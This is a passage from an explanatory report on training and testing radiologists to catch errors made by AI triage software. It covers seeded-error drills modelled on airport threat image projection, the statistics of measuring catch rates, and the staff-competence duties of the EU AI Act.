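A tool's performance can also decline even when nobody deliberately changes anything. The sepsis review cites a survey of 30 studies of sepsis-prediction software in real hospitals. Researchers inconsistently reported the software's performance after its introduction, but it was often worse than before. Sepsis software depends on medical records and treatment habits, which change constantly, so software that reads scans may decline more slowly.

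The same review recommends silent trials, in which a hospital runs a system on current patients without showing staff the output. A hospital could run one for each new version of its triage tool to collect the errors it needs for the training session before any radiologist relies on that version.

### What do published frameworks ask for?

Published frameworks cover much of the knowledge in this programme but rarely require anyone to watch staff apply that knowledge. The best-known general definition of AI literacy comes from Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020). As *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025) quotes it, AI literacy is a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home, online and at work. Long and Magerko had the general public in mind, so a radiologist could meet their definition without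 knowing anything about the software in her own department.

Professional frameworks are more specific to the job. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* finds broad agreement on a core that includes the strengths and limits of algorithms, biased data and appropriate reliance. It also cites a literature survey that found wide differences between programmes and no consensus. Kitamura and colleagues wrote their syllabus for four professional societies in medical physics, radiology and imaging informatics. They list what users should know, including the risk of automation bias, but deliberately leave the teaching method to others. An awareness session already teaches users about automation bias, which addresses only part of the problem.

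Under Britain's radiology curriculum, trainees have been expected to be able to evaluate AI critically since 2021. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, no postgraduate medical examination or appraisal tests whether they can, and many other specialties, such as general surgery and internal medicine, do not include AI in their curricula. The Royal College of Radiologists offers an optional AI course, which doctors pay for themselves.

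Agarwal and colleagues propose adding cases to the final radiology examination in which the AI is wrong, so that candidates have to override it. Of all the proposals here, this comes closest to testing what a reviewer has to do. They also suggest revisiting the topic of AI at several stages of training. But a radiologist may work for 30 years after her last examination, using software that did not exist when she took it.

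*The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026), issued in February as voluntary guidance, is the most recent official framework for workplaces. Its five content areas are how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. It recommends hands-on practice with feedback, training for managers and regular updates to the material, and it warns against treating AI literacy as a one-time event.

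These are good principles, but the Department wrote them for every worker in the country and mainly with generative AI in mind. Advice on writing better prompts does not help someone whose software flags scans without a prompt. The Department also suggests that programmes evaluate whether people are gaining practical skills, but it sets no test or standard, so an employer could follow the framework and never find out whether its staff catch errors.

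### Reviewers, supervisors, owners and buyers

The people around the reviewer need training too, and most of it should differ from hers.

| Role | What to learn | How to show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | The tool's errors and the checking procedure | Catches wrong outputs and accepts right ones in drills |
| Supervisor | How to judge a check and discuss mistakes without blame | Finds the poorly checked cases in a sample of a colleague's work |
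| System owner | How to measure errors, test updates and respond to reports | Detects a known change in a test version of the tool |
| Buyer | How to compare a supplier's claims with local needs | Obtains error rates for patients like the hospital's own |

The syllabus by Kitamura and colleagues covers users and purchasers, along with developers and the doctors who advise them, but has no separate part for supervisors. That is a serious gap if the hospital expects supervisors to give feedback. Agarwal and colleagues note that many supervisors are still learning about AI and may feel unable to teach it or judge a trainee's competence. The simplest remedy is for supervisors to do the same drills as their staff, preferably a month before them.

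The system owner keeps the tool working safely after the hospital has bought it. She does not have to be a radiologist, but she needs one to tell her which changes matter to patients. In a small hospital she may also be the supervisor. Ideally she is not also the buyer, because a buyer may be reluctant to find fault with an expensive purchase.

Kitamura and colleagues advise buyers to check which patients the supplier tested the tool on, and to budget for monitoring it after purchase. The purchase also determines whether most of this programme is possible. Before signing, buyers should ask whether the hospital can hide the tool's output for unaided sessions, extract records of what staff accepted and overruled, and delay an update until it has tested the new version. These capabilities will be hard to add after the contract is signed.

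### An example year for 12 radiologists

This example uses the imaginary triage tool and a team of 12. The hours are assumed, and nobody has shown that this is the best way to divide them.

In January, each radiologist spends four hours on induction. She has an hour on the tool's page, an hour on the checking procedure, an hour and a half of practice on 30 scans with feedback, and half an hour on the rules for disagreement. From February to December she does a 20-minute drill each month.

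In March, June, September and December, she has a 90-minute session. For the first hour she reads 30 stored scans without AI flags. For the last half hour she and a supervisor go over her results and the mistakes she made in her real work that quarter.

The supplier updates the software in April and October. Each time, the system owner tests the new version on stored scans before staff use it, and then everyone attends a one-hour session. If the new version no longer misses bleeds near the brainstem, the team drops the step that addresses this, so that the procedure doesn't keep getting longer.

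| Activity | Each radiologist | All 12 | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 4 h | 48 h | 16 h |
| 11 monthly drills | 3 h 40 min | 44 h | 33 h |
| 4 unaided sessions | 6 h | 72 h | 20 h |
| 2 update sessions | 2 h | 24 h | 24 h |
| Total | 15 h 40 min | 188 h | 93 h |

The total is 281 hours. If each radiologist works 200 eight-hour days a year, this is about 1.5% of the team's working time. At 50 scans of all kinds a day, the 188 hours of training alone displace about 1,175 scans, which the hospital has to reassign or delay. In the second year only new staff need the induction, so the total falls to about 217 hours.

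### Is it worth the time?

Whether the programme is worth the time depends on how many more bleeds it helps radiologists find, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the radiologists overlook 12 of the 60 bleeds the tool misses in a year, and the programme cuts the 12 to 6. The hospital would spend about 47 hours for each extra bleed found. If it led to only one extra find, the hospital would spend 281 hours on it, or about seven weeks of one person's work. That could still be worthwhile if the bleed would have killed someone, but the hospital could probably help more patients by using the time another way.

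A department without time for the whole programme should start with the drills and their feedback, which have the best evidence and take 77 hours including preparation. The update sessions should come next, because drills on an old version could teach people to look in the wrong places. The unaided sessions take 92 hours and their evidence comes from other settings, so they are the obvious ones to reduce, perhaps from four a year to two. A department with many trainees should be more reluctant to cut them.

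Hospitals with the same software could also share cases, which would reduce the 93 hours of preparation, although the tool may make different errors on each hospital's patients. Teaching could also be automated. Agarwal and colleagues describe RadBytes, a tutoring program in which a language model compares trainees' reports with expert-verified readings. It gives immediate feedback and may save teachers' time, but it does not interpret the images and cannot point to the abnormality a trainee missed. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* notes that radiology departments want to measure competence without adding to teachers' workload, so such programs will be attractive.

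Ibrahim and colleagues argue that education may bring diminishing returns when a system's design encourages over-reliance. The hospital should therefore correct the tool's settings before paying for 281 hours of training.

### Would staff get tired of it?

If the hospital adds the programme to a full working day, a radiologist with 30 scans waiting may click through a drill as quickly as many hospital staff left the phishing-training pages. She needs protected time for it. The hospital should also drop any yearly awareness lecture that the induction replaces.

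Drills can be too frequent. According to the sepsis review, clinicians lose trust in alerts and respond less when too many turn out to be false. Radiologists could similarly respond less to drills if most teach them nothing new. A radiologist who has done well for a year could do one drill every two months, while a colleague who often overlooks unflagged bleeds continues every month. A good year with only 33 missed bleeds could partly be luck, so the hospital should still test the first radiologist from time to time.

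### Could practice on errors make staff distrust the tool?

Training could also make people reject good advice from AI, which would do real harm. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the AI alone performs much better than people working with it in most experiments, partly because people already reject good advice. The lesson for Estonian pupils seemed to make them do this more, and *To Err Is AI!* warns of the same risk.

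Other training on an AI's weaknesses has instead made people rely on the AI more. The descriptions of AI behaviour had this effect in cases they did not describe, and the lessons by Mozannar and colleagues made people adopt the AI's answers more often. One likely reason is that in both cases people learned which outputs to doubt instead of being warned about AI in general.

The drills should therefore reward her for accepting correct flags. If she starts to reject more of them at work, the team can put fewer errors into the drills and remind her how often the tool is right. But if she rejects fewer correct flags and also overlooks more unflagged bleeds, she has only learned to agree with the tool more often.

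## How can an organisation tell whether staff still catch the tool's errors?

An organisation can measure whether staff catch a tool's errors only if it knows which outputs were wrong. The most direct way is to plant known errors in the work, then count how many of them staff catch and how many correct outputs staff reject. Airports have long done something similar with fake bombs in X-ray images. Their results suggest that planted errors work well for monitoring a team, but that judging one person fairly takes hundreds of planted errors.

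### Why the usual figures mislead

Course completion and self-reported confidence are weak evidence of whether staff catch errors, although most hospitals already record the first and can easily ask about the second. The yearly security course at UC San Diego Health had no detectable benefit for the staff who took it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

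The override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, seems more useful because it measures what they do. But suppose three departments each review 1,000 outputs and override 50.

| Department | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 (25%) | 0 |
| C | 50 | 5 (10%) | 45 (5%) |

All three departments have an override rate of 5%. Department A overrides every error and nothing else, B lets 150 errors through, and C does little better than if it rejected outputs at random.

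A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening, several studies have found that people comply with automated alarms more often when more of the alarms are genuine. That is a sensible response to a better tool. If an update halved the imaginary triage tool's 45 false flags a year, a radiologist who overruled every false flag would go from 45 overrides to about 22. Her manager would see the same fall if the tool had not changed and she had stopped checking half of its flags.

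### What to measure instead

Two shares separate the three departments:

share of wrong outputs caught = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

share of correct outputs rejected = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

When the tool misses a problem, a reviewer has to find it herself to catch the error. It is harder to measure how often staff catch wrong outputs than how often they accept correct ones, because wrong outputs are rare and often nobody knows about them. Ordinary work contains plenty of correct outputs, though someone still has to confirm that they were correct.

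A radiologist may miss a tool's error because the tool misled her or because she would have misread the scan anyway, and a hospital cannot tell which from a low catch rate alone. It can separate the two if she records her own reading before she sees the tool's answer. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for this. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps a correct reading when the tool contradicts it. Relative AI reliance is how often she gives up a wrong reading when the tool offers the right one.

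Suppose a radiologist sees 20 wrong outputs and reports 12 of the cases correctly, a catch rate of 60%. If her first reading was right in 16 cases, she abandoned a correct reading in four of them, and her relative self-reliance is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. In the other four cases, she was wrong before the tool could influence her. Drills on the tool's errors might help her keep her correct readings, but to avoid the other four mistakes she needs to get better at reading scans.

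Staff are less likely to over-rely on the tool if they make their own decision before seeing its output. A hospital that asks for these first readings only during tests will therefore get results that overstate how well staff catch the tool's errors in everyday work.

Software logs can add some information about how staff check, such as whether a radiologist opened the scan before the tool's marks, scrolled through every slice or compared it with an earlier scan. If she signs off unflagged scans after five seconds, she is not checking them properly. A long viewing time is much weaker evidence of how well she checked, as the Berlin experiments showed. Staff who know the hospital times them can also leave a scan open while they do something else.

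### Measuring how reliance changes over months

A test in the first week may not predict what staff will do after six months with the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

One proposal is to compare people with different histories of using the tool at the same point in time. The invented figures below illustrate what such a trial could reveal about breast screening.

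| History with the tool | Cancers found per 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Never had it | 80 |
| Got it today | 88 |
| Have used it for six months | 84 |
| Used it for six months, lost it today | 76 |

A trial that compared only the first and third groups would show that the tool helps radiologists find four more cancers. It would not show that the tool helped them find eight more at first (the immediate effect) and that half of this benefit disappeared with use (the habituation effect). The last group found four fewer cancers than radiologists who never had the tool. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, and it would be a sign that unaided skill had declined.

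Some trials show each doctor the algorithm's advice on only some cases. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if people's habits change, because a doctor's unaided decisions may already reflect her experience with the tool. Their own design avoids this bias by randomly assigning people to start or stop using the tool at different times, but its estimates are less precise for the same number of people. A team of 12 is too small for such a trial, but a group of hospitals could run one if the supplier did not update the tool during it.

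### Fake threats at the airport

Planting signals is an older idea than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent, quoted by Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*, wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

The airport version is called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that airports do this with 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Some systems instead show a stored image of a whole bag with a threat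 inside.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, sets rules for these systems. The system must not give the screener any sign that a fake is coming. Afterwards, she must get a message if she found a fake, missed one, or responded when there was none. The system must show her any fake she missed and be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months.

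Fakes may also improve detection by making threats less rare. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes experiments with simulated video surveillance. People missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent.

A hospital could not copy the airport method unchanged. The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automated explosive detection, so the fake threats tested whether screeners could find a threat, not whether they could reject a machine's wrong answer. To test for automation bias, a hospital has to plant a scan with a wrong output from the tool.

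### Do the fakes measure real performance?

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gives the reliability of the score, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance.

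Reliability rises with the number of fakes. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have:

new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula, known as the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport data well.

| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Fakes needed per screener, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions with consequences for one person | 214 |
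| 0.9 | The same decisions, ideally | 481 |

The average screener was shown 345 fakes in six months. A radiologist doing the monthly drills on the imaginary triage tool would practise on only 33 missed bleeds in a year. If radiologists differ as much as the screeners did, the formula gives her score a reliability of about 0.38, so more than half of the variation between colleagues' scores would be due to chance.

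Screeners who scored higher on the fakes were better at catching real prohibited items. When the airport sent people through security with real items in their bags, screeners caught 79% of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which would raise a catch rate of 79% to about 85%.

Airport screeners caught a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones, so their scores overstated how well they detected real items. The average score also rose over four years, until so many screeners scored near the maximum that the scores no longer distinguished well between them. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data do not show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest fakes when the average approaches 90%.

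Some of the fake threat images used to test X-ray screeners are easy to recognise as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 fake images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible technical flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to look for these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

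A hospital also needs to know how often staff raise false alarms, which Buser and colleagues could not calculate for the airport's screeners. The airport's system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics.

### Regular practice away from the checkpoint

Screeners also practise on a computer, which CASRA says several studies have consistently shown to be essential. At two airports, screeners who trained for about 20 minutes a week became much better at recognising home-made bombs. At first they found these far less often than guns, but after several months they found both equally well.

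The European Commission requires screeners who operate X-ray equipment to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Fake threat images shown during checkpoint work can replace these hours if the image library contains at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of their working time on the equipment. Employers must evaluate screeners every six months, tell them the results and use the results to plan their training. Screeners must also requalify at least every three years.

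Twenty minutes a week adds up to almost nine hours in six months, so the airport results do not show that the legal minimum of six hours is enough.

The EU has since tightened the rules. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), training should preferably be spread evenly over each six months, which makes it harder to cram the hours into one week. Since January 2026, a training institute that certifies screeners for the authorities has had to be independent of the screeners' employers and instructors, except for some practical tests. A hospital could apply the same principle by having someone other than the trainer choose the seeded errors and score whether staff catch them.

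### Second readings and audits

Doctors also find real errors through blind double reading and audits. In blind double reading, two radiologists read the same scan without seeing each other's opinion, and they or a third reader settle any disagreement. In an audit, a senior colleague reviews a sample of finished cases.

Double reading works best when the two readers make different mistakes. The imaginary triage tool misses 60 bleeds a year across the team of 12. If each reader independently overlooks one in five of these, both will miss only two or three (60 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4). But if both overlook the same scans because the tool didn't flag them, they could miss as many as 12 bleeds. The hospital can reduce this risk by hiding the tool's output from the second reader. Disagreements between the two readers then also help show where the tool may have influenced the first.

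Rare errors are hard to find by audit. If single readers overlook 12 bleeds among the team's 12,000 head scans, a random audit has to cover 1,000 scans to find one on average. An audit of scans from patients who soon returned with worse symptoms would find more, but it would not show how often errors happen in ordinary work. A sensible audit would combine such cases with a small random sample.

| Method | What it finds | Main weakness |
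| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors | The share of known errors that staff catch | The errors may not resemble real ones |
| Blind double reading | Real errors that one reader made and the other did not | Every scan needs a second reading |
| Random audit | Real errors and wrong rejections in ordinary work | It finds few rare errors |
| Later diagnoses | Errors that turned out to matter | They may arrive months later |

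### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a radiologist catches 16 of 20 seeded errors. Her score is 80%, but with another 20 errors it could easily have been different. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives the range of true catch rates that fit her score:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is her score, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, her true rate is between about 58% and 92%, so she could be one of the best readers in the department or someone who misses two errors in five.

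A pass mark would therefore treat people unfairly. If all 12 radiologists had a true catch rate of 80% and anyone who caught fewer than 14 of 20 errors had to retrain, on average one of the 12 would fail by bad luck. A radiologist with a true rate of only 60% would have a one in four chance of passing.

The numbers work better for a team. To compare two rounds of testing, the hospital needs roughly this many seeded errors in each round:

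n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 80% to 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80.

| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Seeded errors needed in each round |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 36 |
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |

Twelve radiologists can provide 80 results if each sees about seven seeded errors per round. A single radiologist would have to see all 80, which at 33 missed bleeds a year would take almost two and a half years per round. By then the tool would probably have changed.

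Eighty cases per round is a minimum for the team, because one person's results tend to be similar and so provide less information than results from 80 different people. The two rounds also need to be equally difficult. The simplest way to do this is to collect 160 cases and divide them at random between the rounds.

### What can go wrong with seeded errors?

The worst outcome of testing staff with planted errors is harm to a real patient, so a hospital should never change the tool's output on a live case. It should use stored scans from past patients under invented names, and its software should stop any report on these scans from reaching a ward or a medical record. The test should end as soon as the radiologist marks a bleed, before she phones anyone about the fictitious patient.

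Planted scans can also delay real ones. A false flag moves a scan to the top of the reading list, possibly ahead of a patient who is bleeding, so the hospital should use planted false flags only in drills. A planted scan with a missed bleed waits in the ordinary queue, where it does less harm but still takes time to read. At 50 scans in an eight-hour day, 80 extra scans take the team about 13 hours.

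Staff may learn to spot the tests. The hospital can make them harder to spot by using recent scans from its own scanners and retiring each scan after use. Similarly, under the European rules, a screener should not see the same stored image of a whole bag twice within 12 months. After each test, the software could ask the radiologist whether she had guessed it was a test, and the hospital could drop the cases that radiologists often identify as tests.

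Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem at airports, where screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake. This is one reason the researchers want airports to keep using real items in covert tests. A hospital should likewise include real missed bleeds in its feedback, so that staff do not start to think every unflagged bleed is a test.

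Seeding errors also changes the performance it is meant to measure. A radiologist who meets five missed bleeds a year in ordinary work would meet 19 if the hospital added seven in each of two rounds. The surveillance experiments suggest that she would become better at finding them. That is good for patients, but her score would overstate how well she would do without the tests. Seeding too many errors can also lead staff to raise more false alarms. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes a study of simulated baggage searches in which this happened when 98% of bags contained a target. Hospitals would not seed errors at that rate, but they should still watch for a rise in the number of correct results that staff reject.

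The hospital can plant the errors in bursts or spread them out. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets* reports that short bursts of fake threats, spaced further apart, work just as well as random insertion. Bursts would be easier to organise, but radiologists might notice one and be more careful for the rest of the week, so spreading the errors over a few months is better for measuring everyday performance.

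Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If a hospital did the same, radiologists who could lose pay over a bad score would have good reason to warn each other about the tests, which could make the results useless. The hospital should tell staff in advance that it plants errors and what it does with the results. Individual results should go only to the radiologist and her trainer, to help them choose her practice cases.

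An extreme result is an exception. If someone catches only 5 of 20 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 11% and 47%, and a supervisor should review their recent work straight away.

### When to retrain, redesign or withdraw

The hospital should decide before the first test how it will respond to each possible result, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

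| Result | Likely problem | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team catches far fewer errors than in the last round | Staff check less, or the tool makes new kinds of error | Look for a change in the tool, then retrain staff on the errors they missed |
| Staff miss the same errors when they read without the tool | They cannot recognise the problem | Teach the reading skill |
| Staff reject more correct outputs but catch no more wrong ones | They distrust the tool in general | Include more correct outputs in the drills |
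| Staff catch errors in drills but miss similar ones in daily work | They have too little time, or the display makes checking hard | Change the caseload or redesign the display |
| Retraining makes no difference | Training is the wrong remedy | Redesign the tool or the task |
| Staff find fewer problems with the tool than without it | The tool does more harm than good | Withdraw it |

With 80 seeded errors in each round, "far fewer" should mean a fall of about 14 percentage points, for example from 64 errors caught to 53. If staff were still as good at catching errors, a fall that large would happen by chance in only about one in 40 comparisons.

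A low catch rate alone does not justify withdrawing a tool. The imaginary triage tool flags 95 of every 100 bleeds. If radiologists accept all the correct flags and catch 80% of the five missed bleeds, they find 99. If they catch none of the five, they still find 95. Whether 95 is acceptable depends on how many they would find without the tool. If they would find 97, the tool improves detection only while they catch more than 40% of the bleeds it misses. The hospital would also have to consider how much sooner patients get treatment because the tool moves their scans up the list.

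A single hospital will struggle to distinguish 95% from 97% reliably. It would need about 1,500 bleeds read with the tool and another 1,500 read without it, but its whole team sees 1,200 a year. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their results. If a new version starts to miss large, obvious bleeds, however, the hospital should switch the tool off the same day and analyse the data later.

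## What do laws and regulators require of staff training?

The EU's AI Act requires employers to help staff who use AI to understand it, but not to show that the training works. An amendment in July 2026 weakened this duty. Stricter rules for people who oversee high-risk systems, including much medical software, start in December 2027 or August 2028. These rules don't specify a test or an interval for refresher training, though EU law specifies both for airport screeners.

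### The duty to support AI literacy

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work, such as a hospital that buys software for reading scans. Article 4 has applied to both since 2 February 2025. Its original version required them to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025).

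The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Employers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They still have to consider what their staff already know, where the system is used and whom it affects. But under the new article, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

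*Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls this a binding obligation of means, meaning that an employer has to take suitable steps but does not break the law just because someone learns little from them. The legal text is a compromise between the Council, which represents national governments and wanted a voluntary version, and the European Parliament, which wanted a stricter one.

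Lawmakers justified the change by saying that strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Both reasons are sensible for a translation agency whose staff use a chatbot, but weaker for a radiology department, where poor training can harm patients. Article 4 covers both organisations. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, it applies in every sector and to organisations of any size, including those that only use chatbots or contractors.

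The amendment may change less in practice than the wording suggests. The old version required only an employer's best efforts to ensure "sufficient" literacy. interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* points out that the Commission chose not to define that term more precisely, which left employers unsure what to do. Under the old version, a regulator could still have argued that radiologists who cannot recognise their software's errors are not sufficiently literate. A hospital can now reply that it never had to guarantee a level of literacy. Giving radiologists the same general video as office staff would be harder to defend, because the hospital must still consider how they use AI and how that affects patients.

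### Courses, certificates and records

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written before the amendment, says that employers need no certificate and can keep an internal record of training and other guidance. It also says that they do not have to measure what employees know, a point that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, repeats on its website. Talent24h's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización*, a Spanish news article, reports that there is still no compulsory course or certificate after the amendment.

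The Commission expects staff, at a minimum, to have a general understanding of AI and to know which systems their organisation uses and what the risks are. People who review a system's output need skills suited to that system. For high-risk systems, asking staff to read the instructions is not enough.

Because the Commission prescribes no course, it sets no interval for repeating one. A hospital that trains its radiologists only once does not automatically breach Article 4. But the amending law describes AI literacy as something people develop throughout their lives, and Talent24h advises employers to update their measures when the tools change. A record of training on an old version of the software would be weak evidence that staff understand the current one.

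National market surveillance authorities, which check that products and their users follow EU rules, have supervised compliance with Article 4 of the AI Act since August 2026. Penalties depend on national law. The Commission says they are more likely if there is proof that poor training led to an incident. The Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation, although she may be able to sue under other laws.

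These rules could discourage hospitals from testing their staff. If a hospital plants errors and finds that its radiologists catch 40% of them, a regulator or a patient's lawyer could use the record of that result against it. A hospital that records only attendance has no such record. Regulators could reduce this risk by treating a poor result as evidence of good practice if the hospital acted on it promptly.

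The Dutch data protection authority seems to expect more. According to SAIG (2026), an unofficial website, the authority's October 2025 guidance has four steps: identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. An employer that follows the last step would at least have to ask whether its training achieved anything, though it could rely on a satisfaction survey to do so.

### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

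Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are more directly relevant to automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

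Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A radiologist who has taken a course arguably still lacks that support or authority if she has no time to check the software or risks blame whenever she overrules it.

The Omnibus left the wording of both articles alone but postponed them. The new date depends on the legal category of the tool.

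| Reviewer | Category of the tool | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control-room operator using an AI safety component in electricity or water supply | Listed high-risk use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Radiologist using AI that needs independent approval as a medical device | Regulated product (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Airport screener using AI in regulated security equipment | Regulated product (Annex I, Section B) | Not directly; aviation-security law applies instead |

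Some tools are harder to classify. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date might apply to the imaginary tool that moves suspected bleeds up the reading list. A hospital should ask its supplier which category a tool belongs to and get the answer in writing.

A hospital cannot avoid these duties by having a radiologist sign every report. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft Commission guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. This makes sense because a reviewer who accepts every AI output adds no protection.

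However, if a system was already in use before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy software in July 2028 and use it for years without coming under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but whether a particular public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on how it is organised.

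The rules for medical software could also change again. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it will limit certain AI Act requirements because product law already gives equal protection. It can limit the supplier's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) but not the hospital's duty to assign competent people (Article 26), so the hospital's duty is more secure.

The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4, but a large company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

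### Is awareness the right legal aim?

Awareness of automation bias is a poor final goal for regulators to set. In Skitka's study, students who had been briefed still followed 43% of the wrong directives. If a supplier adds a paragraph on the bias to its manual and a hospital adds a slide to its induction, staff may know about the bias but catch few additional errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is better than a requirement for awareness alone, because awareness is only one of the abilities it lists and it requires oversight as a whole to be effective. It also places duties on the designer, who controls the display and timing of advice.

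The word "competence" in Article 26 could prove more useful to regulators than "awareness" or "training". Suppose two hospitals train all their radiologists every year and keep complete records, but in a test with 80 planted errors, staff at one catch 32 and staff at the other catch 64. Both hospitals can cite their training as a measure under Article 4. A regulator could use Article 26 to ask whether staff who miss 60% of the tool's errors are competent to oversee it. But the Act does not require the test, so the regulator may have only attendance records, which would not show the difference between the hospitals.

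The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Separation matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, made about as many errors as people working alone. Two officers who both see the system's match first may still make the same mistake, so the checks would protect people better if the second officer did not know which face the system had chosen.

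### How other rules compare

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data-protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the restriction by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

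A reviewer who routinely passes on the machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement under those guidelines. Automation bias could therefore change the legal status of a decision, which gives an employer a stronger reason to care about how reviewers behave than a general duty to train staff does. But agreement alone does not prove that a reviewer had no influence. She may agree with a tool 99% of the time because it is right 99% of the time, and the guidelines do not specify what share of its errors she must catch to count as having influence.

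Neither Britain's radiology curriculum nor the US Department of Labor's framework requires qualified radiologists to prove they can catch errors in the software they use.

| Rule or framework | Who needs training or competence | In what | How often | Must they show performance? | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Anyone using AI for the organisation | AI and its risks, suited to the context | No interval | No | National market surveillance authorities |
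| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People overseeing high-risk systems | The system's limits, automation bias, interpreting and overriding output | No interval | They must be competent, but there is no set test | Mainly national market surveillance authorities |
| GDPR guidelines on automated decisions | People whose review makes a decision more than automatic | Enough to assess and change the decision | No interval | Their review must have real influence, but there is no set test | Data-protection authorities |
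| EU airport screening rules | Screeners who operate X-ray equipment | Recognising prohibited items | At least six hours every six months | Yes, through regular evaluation and requalification | National aviation-security authorities |
| British radiology curriculum | Trainee radiologists | Evaluating AI critically | During specialist training | No examination tests it | Bodies that oversee medical training |
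| US Department of Labor framework | Workers in general | Using AI and evaluating its output | Regular updates recommended | Evaluation suggested, with no standard | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

Only the airport rules both set a fixed interval and require a test. But that test mainly covers finding threats, so copying the rules word for word would not solve automation bias in hospitals.

### Flexible duties or compulsory checks?

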